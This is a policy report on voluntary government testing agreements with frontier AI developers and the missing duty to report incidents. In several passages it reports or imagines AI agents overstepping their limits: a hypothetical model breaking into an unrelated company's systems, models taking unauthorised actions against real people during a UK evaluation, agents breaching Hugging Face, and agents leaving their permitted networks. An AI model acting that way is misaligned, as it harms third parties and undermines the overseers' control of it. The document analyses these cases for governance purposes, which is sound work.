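# Voluntary safety testing agreements for frontier AI and the question of mandatory incident reporting

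## What a testing agreement is and how governments came to sign them

Under a voluntary safety testing agreement, a company that builds advanced artificial intelligence lets a government body examine its models, often before their public release. The United States and the United Kingdom have signed several since 2024, with developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Incident reporting, a separate practice used in aviation and nuclear power, requires an organisation to notify an authority when something has gone wrong. The published testing agreements give governments access to models but seldom oblige developers to report anything. Lawmakers and negotiators now have to decide whether such a duty should exist and which document should contain it.

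On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the body within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests AI models, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often provide versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators can see what the models can do without them. Suppose xAI gives CAISI such a model a month before release. While the evaluators test their copy, xAI's engineers use another copy in-house, and that copy breaks into the computers of a company with no connection to xAI or CAISI. This raises the question of whom xAI must tell about the break-in.

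The announcement covers access, joint research, information-sharing and tests in classified settings, but does not mention notice after an incident. Nothing in the public account of the testing agreement would require xAI to notify either CAISI or the company whose computers the model entered. Another law might still require xAI to report. The law firm Pillsbury notes that California and New York have passed laws on frontier models.

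### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. This definition shifts as the technology advances, which makes it awkward to use in law because a legal duty needs a fixed threshold. The US federal government has set a threshold but keeps it secret. An executive order of June 2026 created the category of "covered frontier model", and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials will share the threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a given model qualifies, according to Fortune (2026).

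A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's capabilities and safeguards before its public release. Safeguards are the measures a developer adds to stop misuse, such as trained refusals, filters and account monitoring. Evaluators may switch the safeguards off to measure whether the model could help someone attack a network or make a biological weapon. They may also leave the safeguards on and try to get past them. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in October 2025 that they had given British and American government testers access to their systems for work on safeguards.

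"Deployment" in that phrase means release to the public. The word can mislead, because a company may have a new model writing its code and running its experiments for weeks during the pre-deployment period. This is internal use, meaning a developer's own use of a model, whether or not it has released that model. The break-in imagined above happens during internal use, when the model has no customers.

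Most testing agreements are memoranda of understanding, which are signed statements of intent that usually create no legal obligation. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), signed by a minister and Anthropic's chief executive, and its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) both end by stating that they are "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". A company that stops cooperating under such a memorandum has broken no contract. The phrase about binding agreements leaves room for a separate contract, for instance on confidentiality, which the public might never see.

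An incident, in the broad sense, is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks the limits people have set for it. If an agent (a model that acts through software tools instead of only answering questions) leaves the network its operator confined it to, that is an incident even if it damages nothing. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, such as when an agent finds a way out of the network but an engineer happens to close it before the agent gets out. Laws that require reports all narrow these definitions, in different ways.

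Testing and incident reporting both give officials information about dangerous models, but neither can replace the other. In a test, the evaluator and the developer agree on a date, a version of the model and a set of questions, and the result describes what the model can do under those conditions. An incident report describes what a model did in an unplanned event, whom it affected and what safeguards it faced. A test might establish that a model can exploit a certain software flaw on a practice network, but it can't show that the model has exploited the same flaw at a hospital. Incident reports, in turn, don't cover dangerous abilities that no one has used yet.

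Testing and incident reporting also differ in who knows the facts first. Government evaluators see their own test results immediately. When a model misbehaves inside a company, the company's staff and perhaps a victim know first, and officials learn of it only if one of them speaks up. This remains true even though CAISI's agreements provide for "post-deployment assessment", because that is also a planned test, done at a later date.

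### Who takes part

CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order on AI, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI. It continued testing models after the change, although Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that observers had expected it to turn from safety to speeding AI up. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and the Commerce Secretary had made it the industry's main point of contact in the federal government. Experts from other agencies join its work through the TRAINS Taskforce, which deals with AI and national security.

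CAISI is not a regulator. NIST describes its job as facilitating tests, research and good practice. Chris Fall became its director in 2026 after his predecessor, Collin Burns, reportedly lost the post within four days. Such turnover can strain the working relationships that voluntary agreements depend on.

The British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government announced it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, with a remit that ranged from chemical and biological weapons to humanity losing control of a superintelligent system. It took its present name in February 2025, in the same week that the department signed its memorandum with Anthropic. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) covered both events together, and its headline reflects the reaction. According to Whittaker's summary,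 the institute says it tests models to help governments understand the risks and to help developers secure their systems. The second reason partly explains why companies sign, since they get their products tested for weaknesses by experts who aren't trying to sell a rival one.

The EU AI Office, by contrast, gets its authority from a statute. It is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, so its access to developers does not depend on their goodwill. The Act's enforcement provisions for providers of these models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the business site Enterprise DNA.

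Other governments have signed more limited agreements. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025. The institute's notice of the signing, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), describes an exchange of information and good practice on how companies evaluate models. A memorandum of this kind does not necessarily give a government access to a model.

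Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed agreements with both the American and British governments. Microsoft and xAI joined the American arrangement in May 2026. The May announcement did not include Meta, but Meta signed a looser White House accord in September.

Outside evaluators are private organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that test models with the developer's permission. Their methods resemble those of the government institutes, but they lack a state's access to classified knowledge about weapons. The newer documents mention both evaluators and auditors. Evaluators examine the model, while auditors examine the company to check whether the controls it claims to have are in place and working.

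### From the 2023 commitments to the Paris Call

The American agreements began in 2023, when the Biden administration wanted developers to test their models before release but had no statute that required it, so it asked for promises. Seven companies made them in July, in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, and eight more, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, followed on 12 September. The companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to share information on managing risks with governments and each other. They also promised to make it easier for outsiders to report vulnerabilities to them, whereas incident reporting would have companies report to outsiders. The White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action".

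On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that turned the general promise into access for a specific body. The memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models from each company before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called them the first of their kind and said the institute would suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British partner.

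Britain signed memoranda with Anthropic on 13 February 2025, with OpenAI in July and with Google DeepMind in December. All three are broad partnership documents that cover public services, scientific research or data centres as well as model testing or security research. Google DeepMind promises UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) presents the work with the institute as foundational research on security and safety. None of the three memoranda contains a clause on giving notice of incidents.

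Most of the documents a negotiator will come across date from 2026. The CAISI agreements of 5 May extended the American arrangement to three more developers, and a spokesperson told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda. Axios saw a sharp change in a White House that had previously put rapid innovation first. But President Trump withdrew a first version of an executive order on advanced AI amid worries about American competitiveness, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's note *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

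He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to the lawyers Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), he told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework by 1 August for developers to engage with the government before they release a model. The government would have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order frames AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. This framing helps explain why so much of what followed is secret.

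The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, but declined to publish it. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that officials went through the draft with companies the next day, after several incidents in which advanced models had seemingly gone rogue. Forlini (2026) wrote that the details would stay with a select group of companies that might choose to take part. Fortune reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while smaller developers were left guessing which models the framework covers and which "trusted partners" get early access. This secrecy is a handicap for anyone drafting a similar agreement, because outsiders cannot check whether the framework contains a duty to report incidents.

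On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a further accord at the White House. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a committee of each board to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time. For now the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary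 "accord" on AI standards*).

The latest document is an international one, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which a group of governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026. Published counts of the signatories differ because the list stayed open. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, without the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA immediately complained that the text lacks enforcement power.

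The complaint is fair when it comes to incidents. The signatories list incident reporting among the matters that need urgent results, and they "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents" among companies, among governments, and between the two. But they do not commit to sharing it, and the Call sets no deadline for reports and names no office to receive them.

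## What the agreements say, clause by clause

Anyone drafting something firmer than the Paris Call has few full texts to work from. The British government publishes its memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in full. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is also public. NIST has published only a five-paragraph press release about the CAISI agreements, without their texts. The White House has not released the voluntary framework that federal agencies wrote under the June order.

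The published British memoranda contain almost no clauses on testing. In the UK government's memorandum with Anthropic, the two sides say they will "continue their research collaboration" through UK AISI. The memorandum with OpenAI refers to an "existing partnership" with the institute. When Google DeepMind signed in December 2025, the institute announced a separate research memorandum with the company. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* presents this second memorandum as an addition to two years of joint work that already included testing models. The terms on which British evaluators test models are presumably in other documents, so a drafter who copies the published memoranda will miss them.

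| Clause | UK memoranda | CAISI agreements, as NIST describes them | June order and reported framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | A department and one developer | CAISI and one developer | Federal agencies and developers that opt in |
| Models | "Frontier models" (Google DeepMind); no stated scope for the others | Frontier models, no published definition | Models above a classified cyber threshold; reportedly closed models only |
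| Access | "Priority technical access" (Google DeepMind); no clause in the others | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Reduced safeguards | No clause | Developers frequently supply such versions | No clause in the order |
| Classified testing | No clause | Yes | Classified benchmarks |
| Confidentiality and intellectual property | Data protection only (Google DeepMind) | Not described | The order lists the topics; the terms are secret |
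| Feedback | Joint research | Voluntary product improvements | Assessments go to developers "as appropriate" |
| Publication of results | No clause | Not described | No clause in the order |
| Duration | 36 months (Google DeepMind); none stated for the others | Not described | None stated in the order |
| Legal force | Voluntary, not binding | Voluntary; legal status not described | Voluntary; no licensing power |
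| Notice of incidents | No clause | Not described | No clause in the order; framework unconfirmed |

### Parties and purpose

The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), names its parties the most exactly of the agreements. They are the department's Secretary of State, acting for the Crown, and Google LLC, of Mountain View, California. This precision is a formality because the memorandum has no legal force, but it would matter a good deal in a binding agreement, where a promise by Google LLC would cover more of the group than a promise by one laboratory within it.

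The stated purposes differ. The British memoranda are broad partnerships. The CAISI agreements are about national security, but NIST also wants them to give the government a clear picture of "the state of international AI competition", so a company that hands over an unreleased model also shows the government how far ahead it is. The June order is mainly about cyber defence.

The government party can also change after a company has signed. CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), a White House office recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. A developer that agreed to share secrets with a technical centre in the Commerce Department may not have expected that the White House might see them. A clause listing who in government may see the information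 would settle this, but none of the published texts contains one.

### Which models fall under the agreement

Google DeepMind's promise covers "its frontier models", a term the memorandum does not define. The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI do not specify any models. This is workable while the partners are on good terms, but it would become a problem if the government ever wanted to complain that a company had withheld a model.

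Trump's order identifies the decision-makers more clearly than the decisions they will make. The agencies must build a classified process to measure "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others before designating a model. The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so the order as worded would not cover a model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at breaking into networks.

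The law firm Ropes & Gray, in an analysis of the order for its clients, warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold. They also cannot comment on the criteria, although they normally could when a federal agency sets a standard. As a remedy, the order lets a developer ask the government about a model still in development. Ropes & Gray also expects foreign developers to hesitate to submit models to an American signals intelligence agency.

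The framework apparently also requires a covered model to be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) attributes these conditions to people briefed at the White House, who had heard no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or of a national security risk. The framework excludes open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and officials included a line saying that nothing in it restricts these models after release.

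As Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, this exclusion oddly leaves out the models that worry Washington most, the open ones from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The framework probably could not have covered them anyway, since a voluntary American agreement has little to offer Chinese companies. The exclusion may not last. A day after the first reports, The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) described talk of including open models.

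### Access, reduced safeguards and classified tests

The phrase "priority technical access" in the Google DeepMind memorandum could mean an early login to the finished product, the ability to retrain the model, or a copy of its parameters. It may or may not include access before release. The people who agreed on the phrase may share an understanding of it, but their successors would have to guess.

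NIST is more specific about CAISI, whose agreements allow tests both before release and afterwards.

The June order gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it "to other trusted partners". Press accounts usually leave out this step and describe the access as lasting up to 30 days before release. The partners are organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that would get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. Because the order doesn't say how long the partners' early access would last, officials might first see a model well over a month before the public does.

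Reports give some of the practical terms. Nolan writes that officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible and to leave out early checkpoints (versions saved partway through training). Officials from across the administration would run the review. The models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models", in Axios' words. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the framework covers internal use, which no clause in the published British and American texts addresses.

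NIST says developers "frequently" provide versions of their models with reduced safeguards, but this describes a practice that the agreements may or may not require. A drafter who wants these versions should request them explicitly. The agreement should also specify who stores the copy and when they must delete it, because a model without its refusals is more dangerous if leaked or stolen than the version on sale.

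None of the published texts specifies who must notify whom when an accident happens during a government's own test. In one such accident in July 2026, reported by Nolan, two companies' models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during a cyber security evaluation that UK AISI ran with some safeguards off.

The CAISI agreements also provide for tests in classified environments. Experts from other agencies may take part in evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Classified testing is useful for biological or nuclear questions because the people who know what a dangerous answer looks like often can't discuss it elsewhere. But the developer may get vaguer results. An engineer without a security clearance could learn that the model failed a test but not which answer failed, and would then have to guess how to fix it.

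### Confidentiality, feedback and publication

The British memoranda barely mention trade secrets, which are what developers care most about. DSIT and Google DeepMind agree to obey data protection law and to exchange no personal data without a separate agreement. The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI have no confidentiality clause. Any real protection for trade secrets would have to come from a separate contract.

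The June order at least lists the areas in which government access is subject to requirements: confidentiality, cyber security, insider risk (the danger that someone with authorised access steals or leaks the model), intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. It leaves the content of those requirements to the framework. Ropes & Gray advises developers to read the terms carefully before opting in, and notes that the choice of trusted partners could have serious competitive effects.

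Nondisclosure clauses also matter for incidents. In the earlier hypothetical, an xAI model broke into another company's computers. If a CAISI evaluator heard about the break-in from an xAI engineer, a strict nondisclosure clause might stop the evaluator from warning the victim. An exception for imminent or continuing harm would burden the developer very little.

Feedback is easier to agree on because the developer gains from it. NIST says its agreements support "voluntary product improvements," which means CAISI can recommend a fix but the company can decline it. Under the order, the agencies choose which benchmark assessments to share with developers.

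The public record contains no promise to publish test results. The research memorandum between UK AISI and Google DeepMind provides for joint research papers, starting with work on AI's economic impact and on monitoring chains of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. But a company can co-write such papers without disclosing its next model's test results. NIST's announcement contains no commitment to publish CAISI's 40-odd evaluations or any later ones. A negotiator who wants results published needs a clause that names who decides on redactions and by what date.

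### Duration, exit and legal force

Only the Google DeepMind memorandum has a fixed term, which runs for 36 months from the last signature, until about the end of 2028. The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI have no end date, and none of the three has an exit clause. Non-binding texts hardly need one, but its absence leaves open the matters it would normally settle, such as the return of model copies, what happens to unfinished evaluations, and whether confidentiality outlasts the agreement.

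The American agreements have already changed once. NIST says that CAISI renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, and that the drafters made the agreements flexible so they could keep up with the technology. This flexibility suits both sides while they get along, but it also means that any incident clause added later could be removed at the next revision.

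Each British memorandum also has a line on procurement. The fullest is in the Google DeepMind memorandum, which says that taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company when it competes for government contracts. This matters because the same document raises the possibility of a "Gemini for Government" offer to departments, and the government needs to keep its testing of a company's product separate from its decision about whether to buy it.

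Nothing in the June order's section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House repeated the point in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order also creates no rights that anyone could enforce against the government, so a developer could not rely on it in court if officials mishandled its model.

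The denial limits only how officials may interpret one section of one order, and it leaves powers under other laws as they were. Ten days after Trump signed, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department, as is CAISI, relied on export controls that it lifted on 30 June. This account of the directive comes from Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that is suing the government, so it is a plaintiff's version, though it cites press reports from the time.

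Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the result a "de facto licensing regime". That phrase is too strong, because the public record doesn't show that developers need permission to release a model. Ropes & Gray predicts more mildly that terms accepted by most of the industry tend to become expectations for everyone. Still, the arrangement was less voluntary in practice in the summer of 2026 than the written agreements suggest.

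### The unpublished framework

The order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework. A White House official conceded this to Axios but added that it "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the 1 August deadline. Allied governments are among those outside the process. When Axios asked whether foreign governments might count as trusted partners, the European Union declined to comment and the United Kingdom did not reply (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*).

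People familiar with the matter told The Daily Signal that the document is secret for national security reasons and because it is still changing. The security argument is strong for the benchmarks. A published threshold would show foreign intelligence services what the NSA regards as dangerous, and might let a developer tune a model to score just below it. The argument is much weaker for the rest of the framework, because an attacker would gain little from rules on who signs the access log or how quickly a company must report a break-in. The second reason is unpersuasive because governments routinely publish drafts and revise them. However, as Axios noted, the order does not require publication.

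Smaller developers object that they have too little information. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the White House generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview. According to Nolan, some companies that release open models don't know whether they could submit one, and they fear that customers will move to closed products that look "government-approved". The exclusion could also help them, because they face fewer obstacles while they catch up. Without the text, nobody can tell which effect is larger. The White House says in its fact sheet that it is "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

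On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left, asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) concedes that the government may have good reason to withhold some portions, but asks for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. It argues that a framework known only to the largest companies invites regulatory capture, and that Congress needs to read the framework before writing a law on the same subject. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Morning Dispatch (*The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*) that if companies were building or testing harmful capabilities, "we wouldn't know".

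A day after the letter, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still unpublished. Protect Democracy had already sued on 1 September, after four agencies failed to produce records it requested under the Freedom of Information Act. It wants the text, the names of the participating companies, the legal authority for the scheme and, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*, the contractual arrangements. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the Office of the National Cyber Director has since declined to hand over key documents.

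### What the texts contain on incidents

The best evidence on how the framework handles incidents is second-hand. Sources told Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) that the framework has no process for companies to report publicly when an unreleased model causes real-world harm. Axios called this a significant gap, exposed when OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face. The report is plausible but should carry limited weight, because companies sent back edits on a draft and, by Axios' account, have since had to rely essentially on memory. It also remains unconfirmed that the framework is silent on incidents, since the sources spoke of public reports and companies could still have a private duty to tell the NSA or CAISI.

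Some provisions in the published documents could cover incident reporting. Google DeepMind and DSIT agree to exchange technical information on topics including "emerging security risks". The UK government and OpenAI say that their work may include a "new technical information sharing programme". The CAISI agreements support information-sharing in general terms. A company could report a break-in under any of these provisions, but it could also keep quiet without departing from the text, because none of them has a trigger, a deadline or a named recipient.

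The June order comes closest in its section on cyber defence, which creates a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The administration launched it on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE. If the imagined xAI model got into the other company's computers through an unknown flaw in a common program, the flaw would be the kind the clearinghouse is meant to collect and fix. But the order makes no similar provision for reports that an AI model found the flaw unprompted and used it in an attack.

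Other governments' agreements offer little precedent. The Japanese institute's exchange of good practice with Anthropic is one example. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes another, signed by Australia and the United Kingdom in May 2026, under which their institutes aim to share information on emerging capabilities and risks and on how to test for them. If a developer told the new Australian institute about an escaped model, this agreement between governments would give the institute a reason to tell the UK institute, but it places no duty on the developer to report the escape.

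## Why the agreements rarely require notice of incidents

The negotiators of these agreements have said very little in public about why none of the published texts requires a developer to report an escaped model. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that when the White House finished its unpublished framework in August 2026, it withheld even the testing metrics and the start date. Any explanation of the omission is therefore an inference from what governments and developers wrote about their aims and from the order of events. Some possible reasons could have kept out a reporting duty altogether, while others would only have made it narrow or confidential.

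### Testing bodies that measure and do not regulate

The agreements may leave out incident notice because testers asked for what they needed for testing. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the British institute three initial functions: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and helping information move between government, companies and researchers. When NIST announced the agreements of May 2026, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, spoke of "rigorous measurement science". Testers with that job want early access to the model, preferably without its refusals, and may see accident reports as another office's responsibility. The memorandum that the Australian Government (2026) signed with Anthropic on 1 April is similar. It provides for "technical exchanges" on capabilities and risks and for studies of AI's economic effects, but has no clause on incidents.

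Yet DSIT had thought about reporting from the start, fifteen months before Britain signed its first memorandum with a developer. In the same 2023 paper, it suggested that the institute might support "a clear process" for AI companies to disclose information about their systems to public-safety bodies where no regulator already had one. It also expected some evaluations to draw on incident reports. A research purpose probably explains why nobody began with a duty to report, but it is a weaker explanation for why all three British memoranda still lacked one.

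The testing bodies also have no power to make anyone report incidents. DSIT wrote that its institute "is not a regulator" and would take no responsibility for release decisions. When US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute in June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to CIO Dive. Officials under him presumably had little interest in a clause that resembled a regulator's reporting rule.

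The testers' lack of power explains why an incident clause would have been hard to enforce, but not why there was no clause, since they could still have asked for one. CAISI had no power to make xAI submit unreleased models either, yet xAI signed an agreement to let it test them. The US government as a whole also had more power than its testing institute. In January 2024 the Biden administration began using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to make developers report their safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The executive order behind the requirement initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). The order was still in force when the institute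 signed its first memoranda in August 2024, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The requirement concerned test results, not accidents, but it shows that officials who wanted compulsory reports could find a legal route to them.

### What developers had to lose

A company's lawyers may see an incident report as evidence that could be used against the company, because a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that such a report could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, listed legal liability as one of four obstacles to reporting, along with loss of intellectual property, damage to reputation, and the fear of taking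 part while competitors stay silent. They added that a duty to disclose test results might discourage some developers from testing rigorously.

This explanation is the best documented, with some of the evidence coming from the companies' side, but that evidence only establishes a worry. Nobody appears to have published evidence that a developer refused an incident clause or that a government asked for one. Developers do sometimes volunteer bad news. Hoefer describes how an Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, an incident that Anthropic itself reported to the government. But a company that chooses what to report keeps more discretion than one that promises in advance to report everything.

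CAISI could easily have addressed developers' fear of going first in May 2026, because it was dealing with three of them at once and could have offered them all the same clause. The risk of lawsuits is harder to address, since a report can serve as evidence whether or not the promise to write it was binding. Even so, a two-line notice that a model got out, with the date and the model's name, gives a plaintiff much less than a full analysis of the causes. Liability would explain why an agreement contains only a weak duty to report, and it could explain why one contains no duty at all if nobody thought to ask for such a short notice.

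Developers may also worry that their reports will reach the public or competitors. Campaigners can request agency records, as Protect Democracy did for the White House framework, and Kolt and colleagues note that logs of real incidents could give competitors commercially sensitive details. But developers already let government testers use unreleased models with the safeguards off, and a rival would surely rather have such a model than an incident log. American public-records law also exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Kolt and colleagues propose reports that describe the dangerous behaviour but omit the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. The risk of leaks is a good reason to limit what a report contains and who reads it, but not to forgo reports altogether.

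### No agreed definition, and a hurry to sign

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reported that, as of July 2025, there was no consensus on what counts as an AI incident, and only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. The US government was still working on definitions when CAISI announced its agreements. Nine days later, on 14 May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incident management whose stated aims included exploring "definitions, lifecycles, and taxonomy".

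*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), the workshop's opening talk, proposed two categories on behalf of NIST and CAISI. In an AI cybersecurity incident, someone attacks the AI system, for instance by stealing the model or poisoning its training data. In an AI-induced incident, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. The speakers called both definitions "working" ones. The second was broad, since their examples of malfunction included hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), which chatbots produce every day. A notice clause based on that draft would have overwhelmed CAISI with reports unless it also limited which harms counted, perhaps to those affecting national security and public safety, as the speakers suggested. An agent that left its network without causing harm would probably have fitted neither category, since nobody had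 attacked it. Federal guidance did not cover that case until October.

The two parties to an agreement only need a list of incidents that both accept, not a wider consensus. Kolt and colleagues drafted such a list in 2024, covering deaths, serious injuries, damage to critical infrastructure, cyber incidents and near misses, and by May 2026 California's frontier AI law contained a definition that anyone could copy. The lack of a definition is a fair excuse for the American memoranda of August 2024 but a weak one for the agreements of 2026. In both years, it would better explain why an agreement had a vague duty to report incidents than why it had none.

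Governments may also have wanted many signatures quickly. The evidence is circumstantial and all American. Three agreements were announced on one day in May, a framework was due sixty days after the June order, and six companies went to the White House in September to join what Duball describes as a self-regulatory framework. Negotiators in a hurry may drop any clause that one company dislikes, so haste could explain why the agreements don't require notice of incidents. This explanation does not fit Britain, which took ten months to sign three memoranda and left incident notice out of each.

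The agreements rarely require notice of incidents, most likely because the bodies involved were set up to measure models and asked for access to models, while developers had no reason to volunteer for a duty that might hurt them in court. Officials probably felt little pressure to insist on that duty before the Hugging Face breach.

### What stands in for a duty

The agreements' general language about exchanging information is easy to mistake for a promise to report incidents. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its brief of 12 May 2026, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguishes three activities that people often confuse.

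In the earlier example, xAI's in-house model breaks into another company's computers. In incident response, engineers urgently contain the damage by shutting the agent down and helping the victim recover. In incident reporting, xAI formally notifies a designated authority because the event met set criteria. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, usually before anything has gone wrong. It might include a warning about a trick that models use to get out of test environments.

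In these terms, the testing agreements cover only information sharing, such as the "technical information exchange" that the UK government agreed with Google DeepMind.

Developers also share information with each other. In March 2025 the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement that covers three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats of unauthorised access to models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including weapons development, cyber attacks and autonomous action. Recipients may use the information only for nine listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their evaluations. The Forum also set up legal arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which suggests that the worry about competitors can be managed. It reports that the first year led to "concrete safety and security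 improvements" but does not describe any. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that the details of how the agreement is implemented and used were unclear.

This scheme would do little for the victim of the imagined break-in. The Frontier Model Forum does not name xAI as a member. A member whose model escaped could tell the others, since autonomy is on the list, but the agreement is voluntary and the Forum is still exploring how to share information with governments. The Forum said at NIST's workshop that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

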